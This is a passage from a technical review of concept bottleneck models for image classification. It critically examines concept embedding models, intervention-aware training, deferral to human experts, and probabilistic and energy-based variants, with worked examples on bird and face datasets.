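The results on photographs are smaller and less certain. On CUB, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 75.9 to 78.1 for the CEM, 70.4 to 76.3 for the soft CBM and 64.3 to 77.7 for the Hybrid CBM. (Some of the published intervals are also hard to believe. The interval for the concept-free network on Trigonometric has zero width, from 98.47 to 98.47, but the five runs must have differed because no single run can score 98.47% on 600 test points.) The CEM clearly beat the concept-free network on CUB, but that network was not especially strong. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, with a different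 backbone, had reached 82.5%. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller backbone, every model lost some accuracy and the ranking stayed the same.

On CelebA, the Hybrid CBM beat the concept-free network by almost the same margin as the CEM did, so the gain seems to come from combining concept labels with a wide bottleneck. Each class is a combination of eight attributes and had only about 46 training photographs, so it makes sense that annotations for six of those attributes would help.

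Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained the models on CUB with random subsets of the 112 concepts. The scalar CBMs lost much of their accuracy as concepts were removed, while the Hybrid CBM and the CEM lost little. With 28 concepts, the CEM reached 76.76% accuracy, compared with 77.11% with all 112. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count this as a practical advantage because annotation is expensive, but it also suggests that the annotated concepts contribute little to the label prediction. Parisini and colleagues note that accuracy stays essentially the same with up to 90% of the concepts removed, and conclude that CEMs rely heavily on leaked information about the label.

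### The Concept Alignment Score

All the concept-based models predicted the concepts about equally well. But concept accuracy only tests the probability p, and in a CEM the label predictor receives an embedding. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore introduced the Concept Alignment Score (CAS), which tests whether photographs with similar embeddings for a concept also have the same true value for it. The calculation for concept i has four steps:

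1. Collect the representation of concept i for each of the N test examples.
2. Sort the examples into ρ clusters with k-medoids, an algorithm that groups nearby points around representative examples.
3. Compute the homogeneity h = 1 − H(Cᵢ|Πᵢ)/H(Cᵢ). Here H(Cᵢ) is the uncertainty about the concept's true value, in bits, and H(Cᵢ|Πᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known.
4. Repeat with ρ = 2, 52, 102 and so on up to N, and average.

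The CAS is the average of these results over all concepts. A concept's representation is its logit in scalar models, and its own unit plus all the unlabelled units in the Hybrid CBM.

In a set with equal numbers of photographs of crows, ravens and goldfinches, the concept "black beak" is true for the first two species, so H(C) is 0.918 bits. If one cluster holds all the crows and ravens and the other holds the goldfinches, no uncertainty about the concept remains and h = 1. If the crows and goldfinches share a cluster and the ravens are in the other, the concept is true for only half of the shared cluster. Two thirds of the photographs then have one bit of uncertainty left, and h = 1 − 0.667/0.918, or about 0.27.

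With three clusters, one per species, h is 1 again. An embedding that encodes only the species therefore gets a perfect score for "black beak" once there are enough clusters, and the average includes only a few small values of ρ. An embedding that encodes only the beak also gets a perfect score. A high CAS shows that the concept can be recovered from the embedding, but not that the embedding is free of other information.

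The lowest scores are also less bad than they look on a scale from 0 to 1. When ρ = N, every example is in its own cluster, so h is 1 whatever the representation contains. When each cluster contains two random examples and the concept is true for half of the examples, half of the pairs agree and h is about 0.5. A representation unrelated to a balanced concept would score about 50% when h is averaged over all values of ρ.

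| Concept Alignment Score (%) | Concept-free | Boolean CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.65 | 99.86 | 99.92 | 98.53 | 98.79 |
| Trigonometric | 63.02 | 85.80 | 97.84 | 73.75 | 97.55 |
| Dot | 57.31 | 93.40 | 87.86 | 72.66 | 95.98 |
| CUB | 82.12 | 81.18 | 80.79 | 83.19 | 86.14 |
| CelebA | 71.66 | 74.48 | 75.56 | 77.48 | 79.47 |

The CEM had the highest score on Dot and both photograph datasets and was close to the best on the other two. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that its representations are at least as faithful to the concepts as those of scalar CBMs. The Hybrid CBM scored more than 20 points lower on Trigonometric and Dot, though this may partly reflect how the researchers defined its representation. On Dot, that representation has 254 unlabelled units and only one labelled unit, so the unlabelled units can dominate the distances between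 examples.

The CUB row is the best evidence of what CAS leaves out. The concept-free network, trained without concept labels, scored higher than both scalar CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that many CUB concepts occur only in certain species, so a network that groups photographs by species also groups them by concept. That explanation is convincing, but it also applies to the CEM. Some of its 86.14% could come from species information in the embeddings, and CAS does not measure how much.

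### The information plane

To explain why embeddings improve accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues borrowed a method from *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). After each pass through the training data, they estimated I(X;Ĉ), the information the bottleneck contains about the input, and I(Ĉ;Y), the information it contains about the label. A plot of one against the other over the course of training is called the information plane.

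The mutual information between inputs and concept representations, I(X;Ĉ), rose throughout training for the CEM and the Hybrid CBM but tended to fall at some stage for the Boolean and soft CBMs. The 2022 paper interprets this fall as the model discarding input information to fit through a narrow bottleneck, and gives it as a plausible reason for the scalar models' lower accuracy.

The concept-free baseline does not fit this explanation well. It also tended to "forget" input information, although its bottleneck was as wide as the CEM's, and it still scored above 97% on all three artificial datasets. So the estimate can fall even when the bottleneck is wide, and accuracy can stay high when it does.

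There is a more basic doubt about whether the horizontal axis measures information at all. A trained network without internal randomness always gives the same output for the same input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in such a network, with smooth activations like the sigmoid, the true I(X;Ĉ) is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If the inputs are a fixed set of examples, it is a constant that does not depend on the weights. In neither case can it rise or fall during training. (Boolean CBMs are an exception, because k hard concepts can carry at most k bits.)

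Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided the infinity by adding random noise to the activations before estimating. The estimate then depends on how far apart the examples are relative to the noise. If training doubles every activation, the true information stays the same, and the label predictor can cancel the change by halving its weights. But the estimate goes up because the examples are now twice as far apart relative to the noise. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed many such studies and concluded that the compression they report is often geometric, meaning the points have moved closer together.

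The 2022 pattern could appear without any difference in information. Soft concepts must stay between 0 and 1, so their values gather at the two ends as the model becomes more confident, while embedding entries have no upper limit and can keep spreading out. The noise variance also differed between models because it was the number of bottleneck units divided by 100, which on CelebA gives 0.06 for a scalar CBM and 0.96 for a CEM. Parisini and colleagues warn against comparing mutual information estimates between representations of different lengths, because the bias in these estimates depends on dimension.

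I(Ĉ;Y) is less problematic, since there are finitely many labels and the true value is therefore finite. Embeddings surely do let more information about the input through, since the architecture allows it and the XOR result requires it, but the information plane adds little independent support for this.

### Predicting concepts the model never learned

In another test of interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM and a Hybrid CBM on CUB with 28 randomly chosen concepts. The two models were about equally accurate on species (76.76% and 77.15%) and on the 28 concepts (95.47% and 95.3%). They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict each of the other 84 concepts from the whole bottleneck. The probes averaged 94.33% accuracy on the CEM's bottleneck and 91.83% on the Hybrid CBM's.

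They took this as a sign that the CEM's bottleneck is considerably more interpretable and would make a good starting point for other tasks. The second claim seems fair, but the first is doubtful because the higher probe accuracy could count against the model under the definition of inter-concept leakage. If the embeddings for 28 concepts contain more information about the other 84 than the true values of the 28 do, the excess is leakage.

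*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept's representation as pure if it predicts other concepts about as well as the concept's true labels do. The paper also shows that CUB's concepts are highly correlated, so the true values of 28 concepts should already help considerably in predicting the remaining 84. The right comparison for the 2022 test would therefore be a probe trained on those true values, but the test doesn't include one. It also doesn't report how accurate a probe would be if it always gave the more common answer. For a concept that is true in 8% of photographs, always answering "absent" is 92% accurate.

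The majority vote in CUB gives every image of a species the same concept labels, so a bottleneck that identifies the species also determines all 84 missing concepts. Both models could predict species well, so both probes may have got much of their accuracy this way. Species prediction does not explain the 2.5-point difference, because the Hybrid CBM was slightly better at it. The CEM's bottleneck apparently contains more information about the unlabelled concepts, or holds it in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Because the baseline is missing, we can't say how much of this is leakage.

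### Clusters within a concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the embeddings for "has white wings" with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The CEM's embeddings formed two clear groups, birds with white wings and birds without. Each group contained smaller clusters, and the nearest neighbours of a test photograph were mostly birds of the same species. The Hybrid CBM's embeddings did not separate the two groups as cleanly.

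They described this as a hierarchy in which the embeddings are grouped first by concept and then by species, and considered it meaningful structure. Parisini and colleagues found similar clusters on other datasets and treat them as visible leakage. Their reading better fits the definition of task leakage. The true value of "white wings" is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit about the species, while identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits. If the embedding for white wings can separate many species that all have white wings, it contains more information about the species than the concept does.

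The clusters do not show why the information is there or how much of it the label predictor uses. Birds of one species look alike, so an encoder trained only on wing colour might also place them near each other, much as Mahinpei and colleagues' frozen encoder preserved the layout of the digits. Later papers tried to measure the leakage directly. In one of them, *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a CEM's leakage scores were roughly twice those of a CBM in a single run.

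### Correct and incorrect interventions

To test interventions, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set randomly chosen concepts to their true values and measured label accuracy as the number of corrections grew. On CUB, they followed Koh and colleagues in correcting related concepts together, using 28 groups. They then repeated the tests with wrong values, because human experts make mistakes.

| Model | Correct values | Wrong values |
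|---|---|---|
| Boolean and soft CBMs | clear gains on CUB, smaller ones on CelebA | accuracy falls quickly |
| Hybrid CBM | little effect | little effect |
| CEM without RandInt | much weaker gains than with RandInt | less relevant, since the model responds weakly |
| CEM with RandInt | large gains on both datasets | tolerates a few errors, then declines |

The CEM responded strongly to correct values on both datasets with RandInt, but much more weakly without it. Parisini and colleagues infer from the weaker response that the "true" and "false" vectors may encode the concept's state only weakly.

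How well the CEM responds to corrected concept values, compared with scalar models, depends on whether the concepts are complete. On CUB, where the concepts are complete, soft CBMs trained jointly or independently tended to respond better than the CEM. On CelebA, where they are incomplete, the CEM did far better, and sequential and independent CBMs improved only mildly.

The two missing attributes explain the CelebA result. Once a user has set all six concepts, a scalar CBM has no other information, and four classes remain possible. If the missing attributes were balanced and unrelated to the other six, the best possible accuracy would be 25%. Real attributes are related, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher, and an independent CBM should come close to it because it trains on the same concept values that the user sets. The CEM's large lead means that its selected vectors still carry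 information from the photograph about the missing attributes, which made corrections more useful in this case. Espinosa Zarlenga returned to this point in 2026 with incomplete versions of CUB.

Wrong concept values quickly reduced the accuracy of the Boolean and soft CBMs. The CEM's accuracy fell only after a few errors, and the Hybrid CBM's barely changed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the CEM's "incorrect" vectors still carry important information about the label, and conclude that users can trust the CEM to handle a few accidental mistakes.

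Suppose a birdwatcher looking at a photograph of a crow sets "black beak" to false by mistake. Black wings without a black beak describe a goldfinch, so a scalar CBM would switch to "goldfinch". A CEM switches to the "false" vector for the beak, but it computed that vector from the photograph, so the prediction may well remain "crow" despite the user's mistake.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list counterfactual questions, such as what the model would predict if the beak were not black, among the benefits of interventions. Asking such a question is the same operation as intervening by mistake, since both set a concept to a value that is false for the photograph. If a model's prediction resists mistaken interventions, it will also resist counterfactual ones, which is a problem for users who want to ask these questions.

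A good label predictor should tolerate some wrong concept values, because with 112 concepts, the other 111 may still identify a crow when one is wrong. But the soft CBM had the same 112 concepts and lost accuracy faster, so redundancy among concepts does not explain the CEM's extra tolerance. More likely, as its designers explained, the CEM's label predictor still receives information about the species from the photograph. To that extent, its robustness comes from bypassing the concept. The Hybrid CBM tolerated wrong values best of all, but this is not a strength, because it also ignored correct ones.

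## IntCEM: training a model together with its requests for correction

RandInt prepares a CEM for corrections during training, but it picks the concepts at random and penalises a wrong label equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty. A birdwatcher may have time to check only three of the 112 concepts, so the choice of concepts matters. *Learning to Receive Help* proposes IntCEM, an intervention-aware concept embedding model, which trains a CEM together with a policy, a small network that selects the next concept for a person to correct.

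When nobody intervenes, an IntCEM predicts in the same way as a CEM. The policy takes the current concept embeddings and a mask μ, a list with a 1 for each concept the person has already corrected and a 0 for every other concept. It outputs a probability for each concept.

### The training procedure

Each training step simulates a short session with an expert, using the concept annotations as the expert's answers. The procedure draws a starting mask, in which each concept has a 25% chance of being marked as already corrected, and a number T of further corrections. T is drawn uniformly between 1 and a maximum that rises from 2 to 6 during training. The policy then picks T concepts one at a time. After each pick, the concept's true value replaces its predicted probability, and the policy receives the updated embeddings before it picks again.

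A concept is either picked or not, so a slight change in the policy's weights usually leaves the pick unchanged, and training gets no gradient. IntCEM solves this with the Gumbel-Softmax trick. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each concept's probability and picks the concept with the highest total, which is equivalent to sampling a concept from the policy's probabilities. To compute gradients, it replaces the pick with the softmax of these totals, a set of positive numbers that sum to 1 and change smoothly with the policy's weights.

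The correction itself is also a smooth function of the mask. The mixing probability for concept i is

p̃ᵢ = μᵢcᵢ + (1 − μᵢ)pᵢ,

which equals the true value cᵢ if μᵢ = 1 and the predicted probability pᵢ if μᵢ = 0. Its slope with respect to μᵢ is cᵢ − pᵢ. So the label loss gives the policy strong feedback about concepts that the model got badly wrong, and almost none about concepts it already had right.

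The full loss is

L = λ_roll · L_roll + L_pred + λ_concept · L_concept.

The concept loss L_concept is the same as in a CEM. The prediction loss compares the label before and after the T corrections:

L_pred = (L_start + γ^T · L_end) / (1 + γ^T)

With γ = 1.1, a mistake after six corrections counts 1.77 times as much as a mistake before them.

The rollout loss L_roll teaches the policy to imitate a greedy rule called Skyline. At each pick, Skyline tries the true value of every remaining concept and chooses the one that gives the correct label the highest probability. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) used Skyline as an approximate upper bound on any policy's performance. Skyline needs the true label, so it can be used in training but not by a birdwatcher who wants to know the species. L_roll is the negative logarithm of the probability that the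 policy gave to Skyline's choice, averaged over the T picks.

### One step with three concepts

Suppose the photograph shows a raven, the starting mask is empty and T = 2. All three concepts are true, but the model has missed that the bird is large.

| Point in the session | Black wings | Black beak | Large | Probability of "raven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
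| After the first pick | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| After the second pick | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

The policy starts with probabilities of 0.2 for wings, 0.3 for "black beak" and 0.5 for "large". Their logarithms are −1.61, −1.20 and −0.69. If the noise added to them is 0.1, 1.2 and 0.2, the totals are −1.51, 0.00 and −0.49, so the policy picks "black beak" even though "large" had the highest probability. The gradient uses the softmax of the totals, which is about 0.12, 0.54 and 0.33.

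Skyline would have chosen "large", because correcting it first raises the probability of "raven" to 0.80. The rollout loss for this pick is therefore −ln 0.5, or 0.69. For the second pick, the policy gives "large" a probability of 0.7 and selects it. Skyline would also choose it, so the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The average, L_roll, is 0.52.

The label loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20 at the start and −ln 0.85 = 0.16 at the end, so L_pred = (1.20 + 1.21 × 0.16)/2.21 = 0.63. The concept loss is the average of −ln 0.9, −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.1, which is 0.88. With the weights used on CUB (λ_roll = 1 and λ_concept = 5), the total loss is about 5.5. Most of it comes from the concept loss, which raises the probability of "large". The rollout loss trains the policy to select size first, and L_end trains the "true" vectors for the beak and size.

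### Accuracy before and after corrections

*Learning to Receive Help* compared IntCEM with a CEM of the same architecture and with scalar CBMs. The table gives species or face-class accuracy, averaged over five runs, after correcting a random share of the concept groups. In the incomplete version of CUB, the models have only 22 concepts, from 7 of the 28 groups.

| Dataset | Share corrected | IntCEM | CEM | Joint soft CBM | Joint logit CBM | Independent CBM |
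|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | none | 78.0% | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.2% | 60.3% |
| CUB | 25% | 88.5% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| CUB | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Incomplete CUB | none | 74.7% | 75.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% | 44.8% |
| Incomplete CUB | 25% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 60.9% | 63.0% | 48.2% |
| Incomplete CUB | 100% | 96.5% | 91.5% | 76.7% | 65.3% | 69.5% |
| CelebA | none | 38.1% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 23.9% | 24.3% |
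| CelebA | 25% | 42.3% | 33.3% | 25.2% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | 100% | 70.0% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 29.4% |

When nobody intervenes, IntCEM is about one percentage point less accurate than the CEM on the two CUB tasks, but it becomes more accurate once corrections arrive. On complete CUB with half of the groups corrected, the CEM reaches only 89.7%, below the roughly 92% of soft and independent CBMs, while IntCEM reaches 96.1%.

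The CelebA gain is suspiciously large. With all six concepts corrected, IntCEM gets 70%, while an independent CBM, which predicts from those six values alone, gets 29.4%. As with the CEM, most of the difference must come from extra information about the photograph that the selected vectors carry, so the score reflects more than the model's use of the six concepts.

Among scalar CBMs trained with the same losses, soft CBMs did not improve, and logit CBMs improved only after many corrections, with large differences between runs. As with RandInt, correcting a scalar unit blocks its gradient.

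### Choosing the next concept

A policy can be as simple as a fixed order that someone works out once on validation data. Chauhan and colleagues argued for choosing separately for each image, and their rule, CooP (for Cooperative Prediction), gives every remaining concept a score:

score = α · uncertainty + β · importance − γ · cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability. Importance is how much the probability of the currently predicted label would change, on average, if the person supplied the concept's value. The average uses the model's estimate of what the person will answer. The weights come from a small validation set. The γ here is unrelated to the γ in IntCEM's loss.

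CooP can miss concepts that the model predicts confidently but wrongly. In the raven example, suppose the model gives "crow" a probability of 0.65. This would fall to 0.15 if the person answered that the bird is large, and rise to 0.70 if they answered that it is not. The model gives "large" only a 10% chance, so the expected probability of "crow" is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.645. This differs from the current probability by 0.005, so the concept gets an importance of only 0.005, although correcting it is the only correction that would fix the prediction. A learned policy could do better because it receives the whole embedding and learns from Skyline's choices, which use the true values.

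CooP still works well in practice. On CUB and two x-ray datasets, it beat random choice and the best fixed order. The gain from five queries is 5 to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but 20 to 25% according to its results section. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that an informed choice of which concepts to correct can reduce label error more than tenfold compared with the usual baseline, for the same number of corrections.

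The next table compares the policies on a trained IntCEM with 25% of the groups corrected. It also includes two artificial tasks, in which the model sees twelve handwritten digits and predicts whether they add up to at least 30. Results on these two tasks are AUCs.

| Dataset | Random | Uncertainty alone | CooP | Learned policy | Skyline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 88.5 | 93.4 | 94.7 | 94.1 | 99.8 |
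| Incomplete CUB | 78.3 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 90.2 |
| CelebA | 42.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 62.5 |
| Digit sums, all 12 digits labelled | 93.8 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| Digit sums, 8 digits labelled | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 91.7 | 98.5 |

The learned policy equals or beats CooP on the digit tasks, but CooP is slightly ahead on both versions of CUB and clearly ahead on CelebA. *Learning to Receive Help* nevertheless describes the learned policy as equal to CooP or better. Asking about the most uncertain concept, which requires no training, also beats the learned policy on two of the three photograph tasks. The learned policy is faster than CooP, which has to rerun the label predictor for each candidate. On CUB, it took about 40% less time per query.

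To test whether the policy matters during training, the researchers also trained an IntCEM on random picks instead of a policy's, then tested both versions with random corrections. On CUB, both reached about 88.5% accuracy at 25%. On CelebA, removing the policy lowered accuracy from 42.3% to 33.5%, about the level of a plain CEM. So on CUB, IntCEM's advantage over a CEM seems to come from training on longer runs of corrections. RandInt covers about 7 of the 28 groups at a time, and an IntCEM session can add up to six more. On CelebA, the rollout loss may be changing the embeddings as well as the policy, since accuracy without any corrections rose from 30.7% to 38.1% as λ_roll increased from 0.1 to 5.

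### What the requests cost

On CUB, each pass through the training data took 65 seconds for IntCEM and 41 for a CEM, and IntCEM needed more passes (224 compared with 174, with large variation between runs). Multiplying these gives about four hours of training for IntCEM and two for a CEM. IntCEM also has more loss weights to tune. Raising λ_roll from 0.1 to 5 on CUB lowered the average concept AUC from 93.4 to 89.6. The paper attributes this drop to the model's reliance on corrections, which weakens the training incentive to predict well without them.

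The IntCEM experiments gave every concept the same cost and switched off the cost term in CooP to match. Equal costs are unrealistic in medicine. For chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues consulted specialists and set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for concepts that are easy, moderately difficult and very difficult to label, since anyone can spot a support device but some findings need a radiologist. CooP achieved more per unit of cost when it accounted for these differences. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to reduce the number of checks by building their order into the model. The concepts form nested sets from coarse to fine, and the user works through them until the prediction is fixed.

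Accuracy after a given number of corrections also doesn't show whether the person's time was well spent. *Measuring What Matters* proposes a score for automation that subtracts the average share of concepts a person checks from the share of cases the model handles. If checking 15% of the concepts raises the share of cases handled from 20% to 40%, this score rises only from 20% to 25%.

### Responding to a correction and using the concept

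Espinosa Zarlenga regards intervenability as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. Passing it is necessary, because a model that ignores corrections cannot be using the concepts much. But IntCEM is trained directly for a high score, which rewards any change in the embeddings that makes the label more accurate after a correction. In four of the five tasks, an impurity score also showed more information about other concepts in IntCEM's embeddings than in a CEM's. *Learning to Receive Help* suggests that this leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer representations, but warns that it could make them less interpretable.

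A CEM tolerates a few wrong corrections, but IntCEM's accuracy dropped sharply after only a handful, and dropped further when the learned policy chose the concepts. This could be a good sign, because the label predictor may now rely on the concept's value instead of bypassing it. However, IntCEM's training corrections use only correct concept values. When a user wrongly sets "large" to true on a crow, the model switches to a vector that the label loss has barely trained for crows, and that alone could lower accuracy.

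Telling these apart would require checking which species the model switches to. A birdwatcher who learned that the crow was large would answer "raven". A model that switches to "goldfinch" has responded to the correction without using it as information about size.

### Experts who make mistakes

IntCEM's simulated experts are always right, both in training and in the main tests. *DeCoDe* (2025) objects to the common assumption that people are inherently more reliable than models, because human performance varies with expertise and familiarity with the task. Mistakes in the training annotations also limit how much corrections help. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a CBM trained on clean annotations reached 99.8% accuracy when every concept was corrected. When 40% of the annotations were noisy, correcting every concept still left accuracy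 below what the clean model achieved without corrections, and small errors in the corrections lowered it markedly further.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training models to defer some predictions to a person. Each concept predictor has a "defer" output next to "true" and "false", and the label predictor has one as well. A wrong prediction by the model adds 1 to the loss. Deferring adds a fixed penalty λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The best strategy is therefore to defer when the model's chance of error is greater than λ plus the person's chance of error.

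Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about a beak and the penalty λ for deferring is 0.1. It should defer to a birdwatcher who is wrong 5% of the time, because 0.05 + 0.1 is less than 0.20, but not to one who is wrong 15% of the time, because 0.15 + 0.1 is more. IntCEM's policy would send both birdwatchers the same question, because it learns which answer would help most if the answer were correct. A deferring model, however, needs examples of the person's answers during training.

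Pugnana and colleagues tested this on CUB with simulated answers based on how certain the original annotators were. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and a model that could defer concepts predicted species no better than one that could defer only the species label. They concluded that deferring concepts has no advantage when the people may be wrong about them. In one photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts, including the underparts, which grass partly covered. The simulated person got some of the five wrong, but the answers still changed the species prediction from wrong to right.

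Deferral helped more when the concepts were incomplete. On 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, the available concepts could not separate cats from deer. With no penalty for deferring, accuracy reached 98.4% while the model predicted 82% of the labels itself. At λ = 0.5, the penalty was too high for deferral to be worthwhile, and accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as an ordinary CBM's.

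These models mostly use scalar concepts and independent training, and the proof that their loss leads to the right deferrals assumes independent training. They decide whether to defer each concept separately, based on the image, so an answer about the beak cannot change whether the model asks about size. The concept loss also counts every concept equally, even one that makes no difference to the species. IntCEM's policy accounts for earlier answers and the label, but does not estimate whether the person will be right.

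## Probabilistic, energy-based and stochastic concept models

In a CEM, correcting one concept does not change the model's estimates of the others. If a birdwatcher marks a bird's breast as yellow, the probability of "yellow belly" stays the same, although birds with yellow breasts often have yellow bellies. Many of CUB's 112 concepts describe the colours of neighbouring body parts, so the birdwatcher may have to make nearly the same correction several times. A concept probability also gives little indication of why a prediction is uncertain. A value of 0.5 for "yellow belly" could mean that the belly is an in-between colour or that it is hidden from the camera.

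Four models from 2022 to 2024 address one or both of these problems. The probabilistic and energy-based CBMs represent concepts with vectors, while the autoregressive and stochastic CBMs use a single hard value for each concept.

### Distributions over concept vectors

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) addresses photographs that do not show what their labels describe. CUB's majority vote gives a bird seen from behind the same belly label as one of the same species seen from the front, and random cropping during training can remove a tail that the labels still describe. An ordinary CBM learns to predict these concepts as if they were visible.

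Their model, ProbCBM, outputs a normal distribution over vectors for each concept, which we can picture as a cloud of points. The network predicts the centre of the cloud and its variance along each entry of the vector. Each concept also has two learned reference points, called anchors, which are the same for every photograph: z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". The model draws points z from the cloud and computes

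p(z) = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

for each one, where the double bars denote straight-line distance and a is a learned positive number. The concept probability is the average over the points. Suppose z⁺ = (1, 0), z⁻ = (−1, 0) and a = 2. A point at (0.5, 0) is 1.5 from the "absent" anchor and 0.5 from the "present" anchor, so its probability is σ(2), or 0.88. A point at (−0.2, 0) gets σ(−0.8), or 0.31. If the model drew only these two points, it would report a probability of 0.60.

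Kim and colleagues measure uncertainty by the size of the cloud, which they calculate as the geometric mean of the variances. Variances of 0.04 and 0.09 give an uncertainty of 0.06, while variances of 0.36 and 0.49 give 0.42. A small cloud halfway between the anchors and a large cloud that covers both have about the same probability, 0.5, but very different uncertainties.

To predict the species, ProbCBM concatenates the sampled vectors of all the concepts, passes them through one linear layer and compares the result with a learned anchor for each species. Because the layer is linear, the concept clouds also determine a cloud for the species prediction, whose volume measures the prediction's uncertainty.

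An intervention replaces the sampled vectors for a concept with the anchor for its true value, which reduces the concept's uncertainty to zero. The anchor does not depend on the image, so a corrected concept contains no other information about the image, as in V-CEM. Uncorrected concepts can still leak such information. In the example above, the points (0, 0) and (0, 3) both have a probability of 0.5, but the label predictor receives the whole vector, so its output can differ between them. Kim and colleagues list leakage as an unsolved problem. Their training method probably limits it, because they train the concept encoder first, without species labels, and add a penalty that pulls each cloud towards a standard normal distribution.

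To test the uncertainty estimates, they covered the centre of each CUB photograph with a patch and counted how often the estimated uncertainty increased. It increased in a larger share of photographs for ProbCBM than for a CBM, a CEM or a CBM with random dropout at test time. However, they measured uncertainty by the size of the cloud for ProbCBM and by the entropy of the predicted probabilities for the other models, so the test compares measures of uncertainty as well as models. The estimates also helped in choosing which concepts to correct, since accuracy rose faster when the simulated expert corrected the most uncertain concepts first than when the order was random.

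Replacing ordinary vectors with distributions barely affected accuracy. On CUB with small images, ProbCBM reached 68.0% and a version with ordinary vectors 67.7%. On AwA2, a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, both reached 88.0%. ProbCBM also gives each concept a separate distribution, so correcting a prediction about a bird's breast still does not change the predictions about its belly.

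### Prediction as a search for low energy

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, connect the concepts through an energy, a score of how poorly several things fit together. Low energy means high compatibility. Their model, the ECBM, has three networks. The class network scores a photograph x together with a species y, the concept network scores the photograph together with a value for each concept, and the global network scores a full set of concept values c together with a species. The joint energy is

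E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c · E_concept(x, c) + λ_g · E_global(c, y),

where Xu and colleagues set both weights to 0.3. The probability of a combination of concepts and species is proportional to exp(−E), so lowering the energy by 1 makes a combination about 2.7 times as likely.

To make a prediction, the ECBM searches for the concept values and species with the lowest joint energy. With 112 concepts and 200 species, there are about 10³⁶ combinations, too many to try one by one. The model instead treats each value as continuous between 0 and 1, adjusts the values by gradient descent with the networks frozen, and rounds the result. The global network's training loss also involves a sum over all combinations, so Xu and colleagues use a sample of them.

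A correction holds one concept at its corrected value and repeats the search over everything else. Suppose a photograph shows a Kentucky warbler, which has a yellow breast and belly, in deep shade. The only other candidate species is the black-and-white warbler, whose breast and belly are not yellow. The joint energies might be as follows.

| Breast | Belly | Energy with "Kentucky warbler" | Energy with "black-and-white warbler" |
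|---|---|---|---|
| not yellow | not yellow | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| not yellow | yellow | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| yellow | not yellow | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| yellow | yellow | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The lowest energy is 0, so the model predicts a black-and-white warbler with no yellow. If a birdwatcher sets the breast to yellow, only the last two rows remain. Their lowest energy is 1.5, so the model now predicts a Kentucky warbler and changes the belly to yellow too. If we convert the energies into probabilities, setting the breast to yellow raises the probability of a yellow belly from 26% to 70%.

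The global network receives a fixed "true" or "false" embedding for each concept, which carries no information beyond the concept's value. Any other information about the photograph reaches the label through the class network, which bypasses the concepts. In this respect the ECBM resembles what *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls concept sidechannel models, which predict the label from the concepts and additional information.

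The energies can also be used to estimate conditional probabilities the model has learned, such as how likely a yellow belly is for a given species. For the black-and-white warbler, the ECBM's estimates differed from the true frequencies by less than 0.01 on average. This is a fairly easy test, since CUB's majority vote makes every true probability within a species 0 or 1.

### Predicting the concepts in sequence

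Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez had already tried to model relations between concepts in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argued that hard CBMs lose accuracy both because the concept set lacks information and because the encoder predicts each concept separately. For example, an encoder that is unsure whether an animal has fur or scales might give each a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as independent, it gives a probability of 0.25 to an animal with both.

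The autoregressive CBM predicts concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and the values sampled for earlier concepts. After sampling "fur", it can therefore give "scales" a probability near zero. The label predictor receives only hard concept values.

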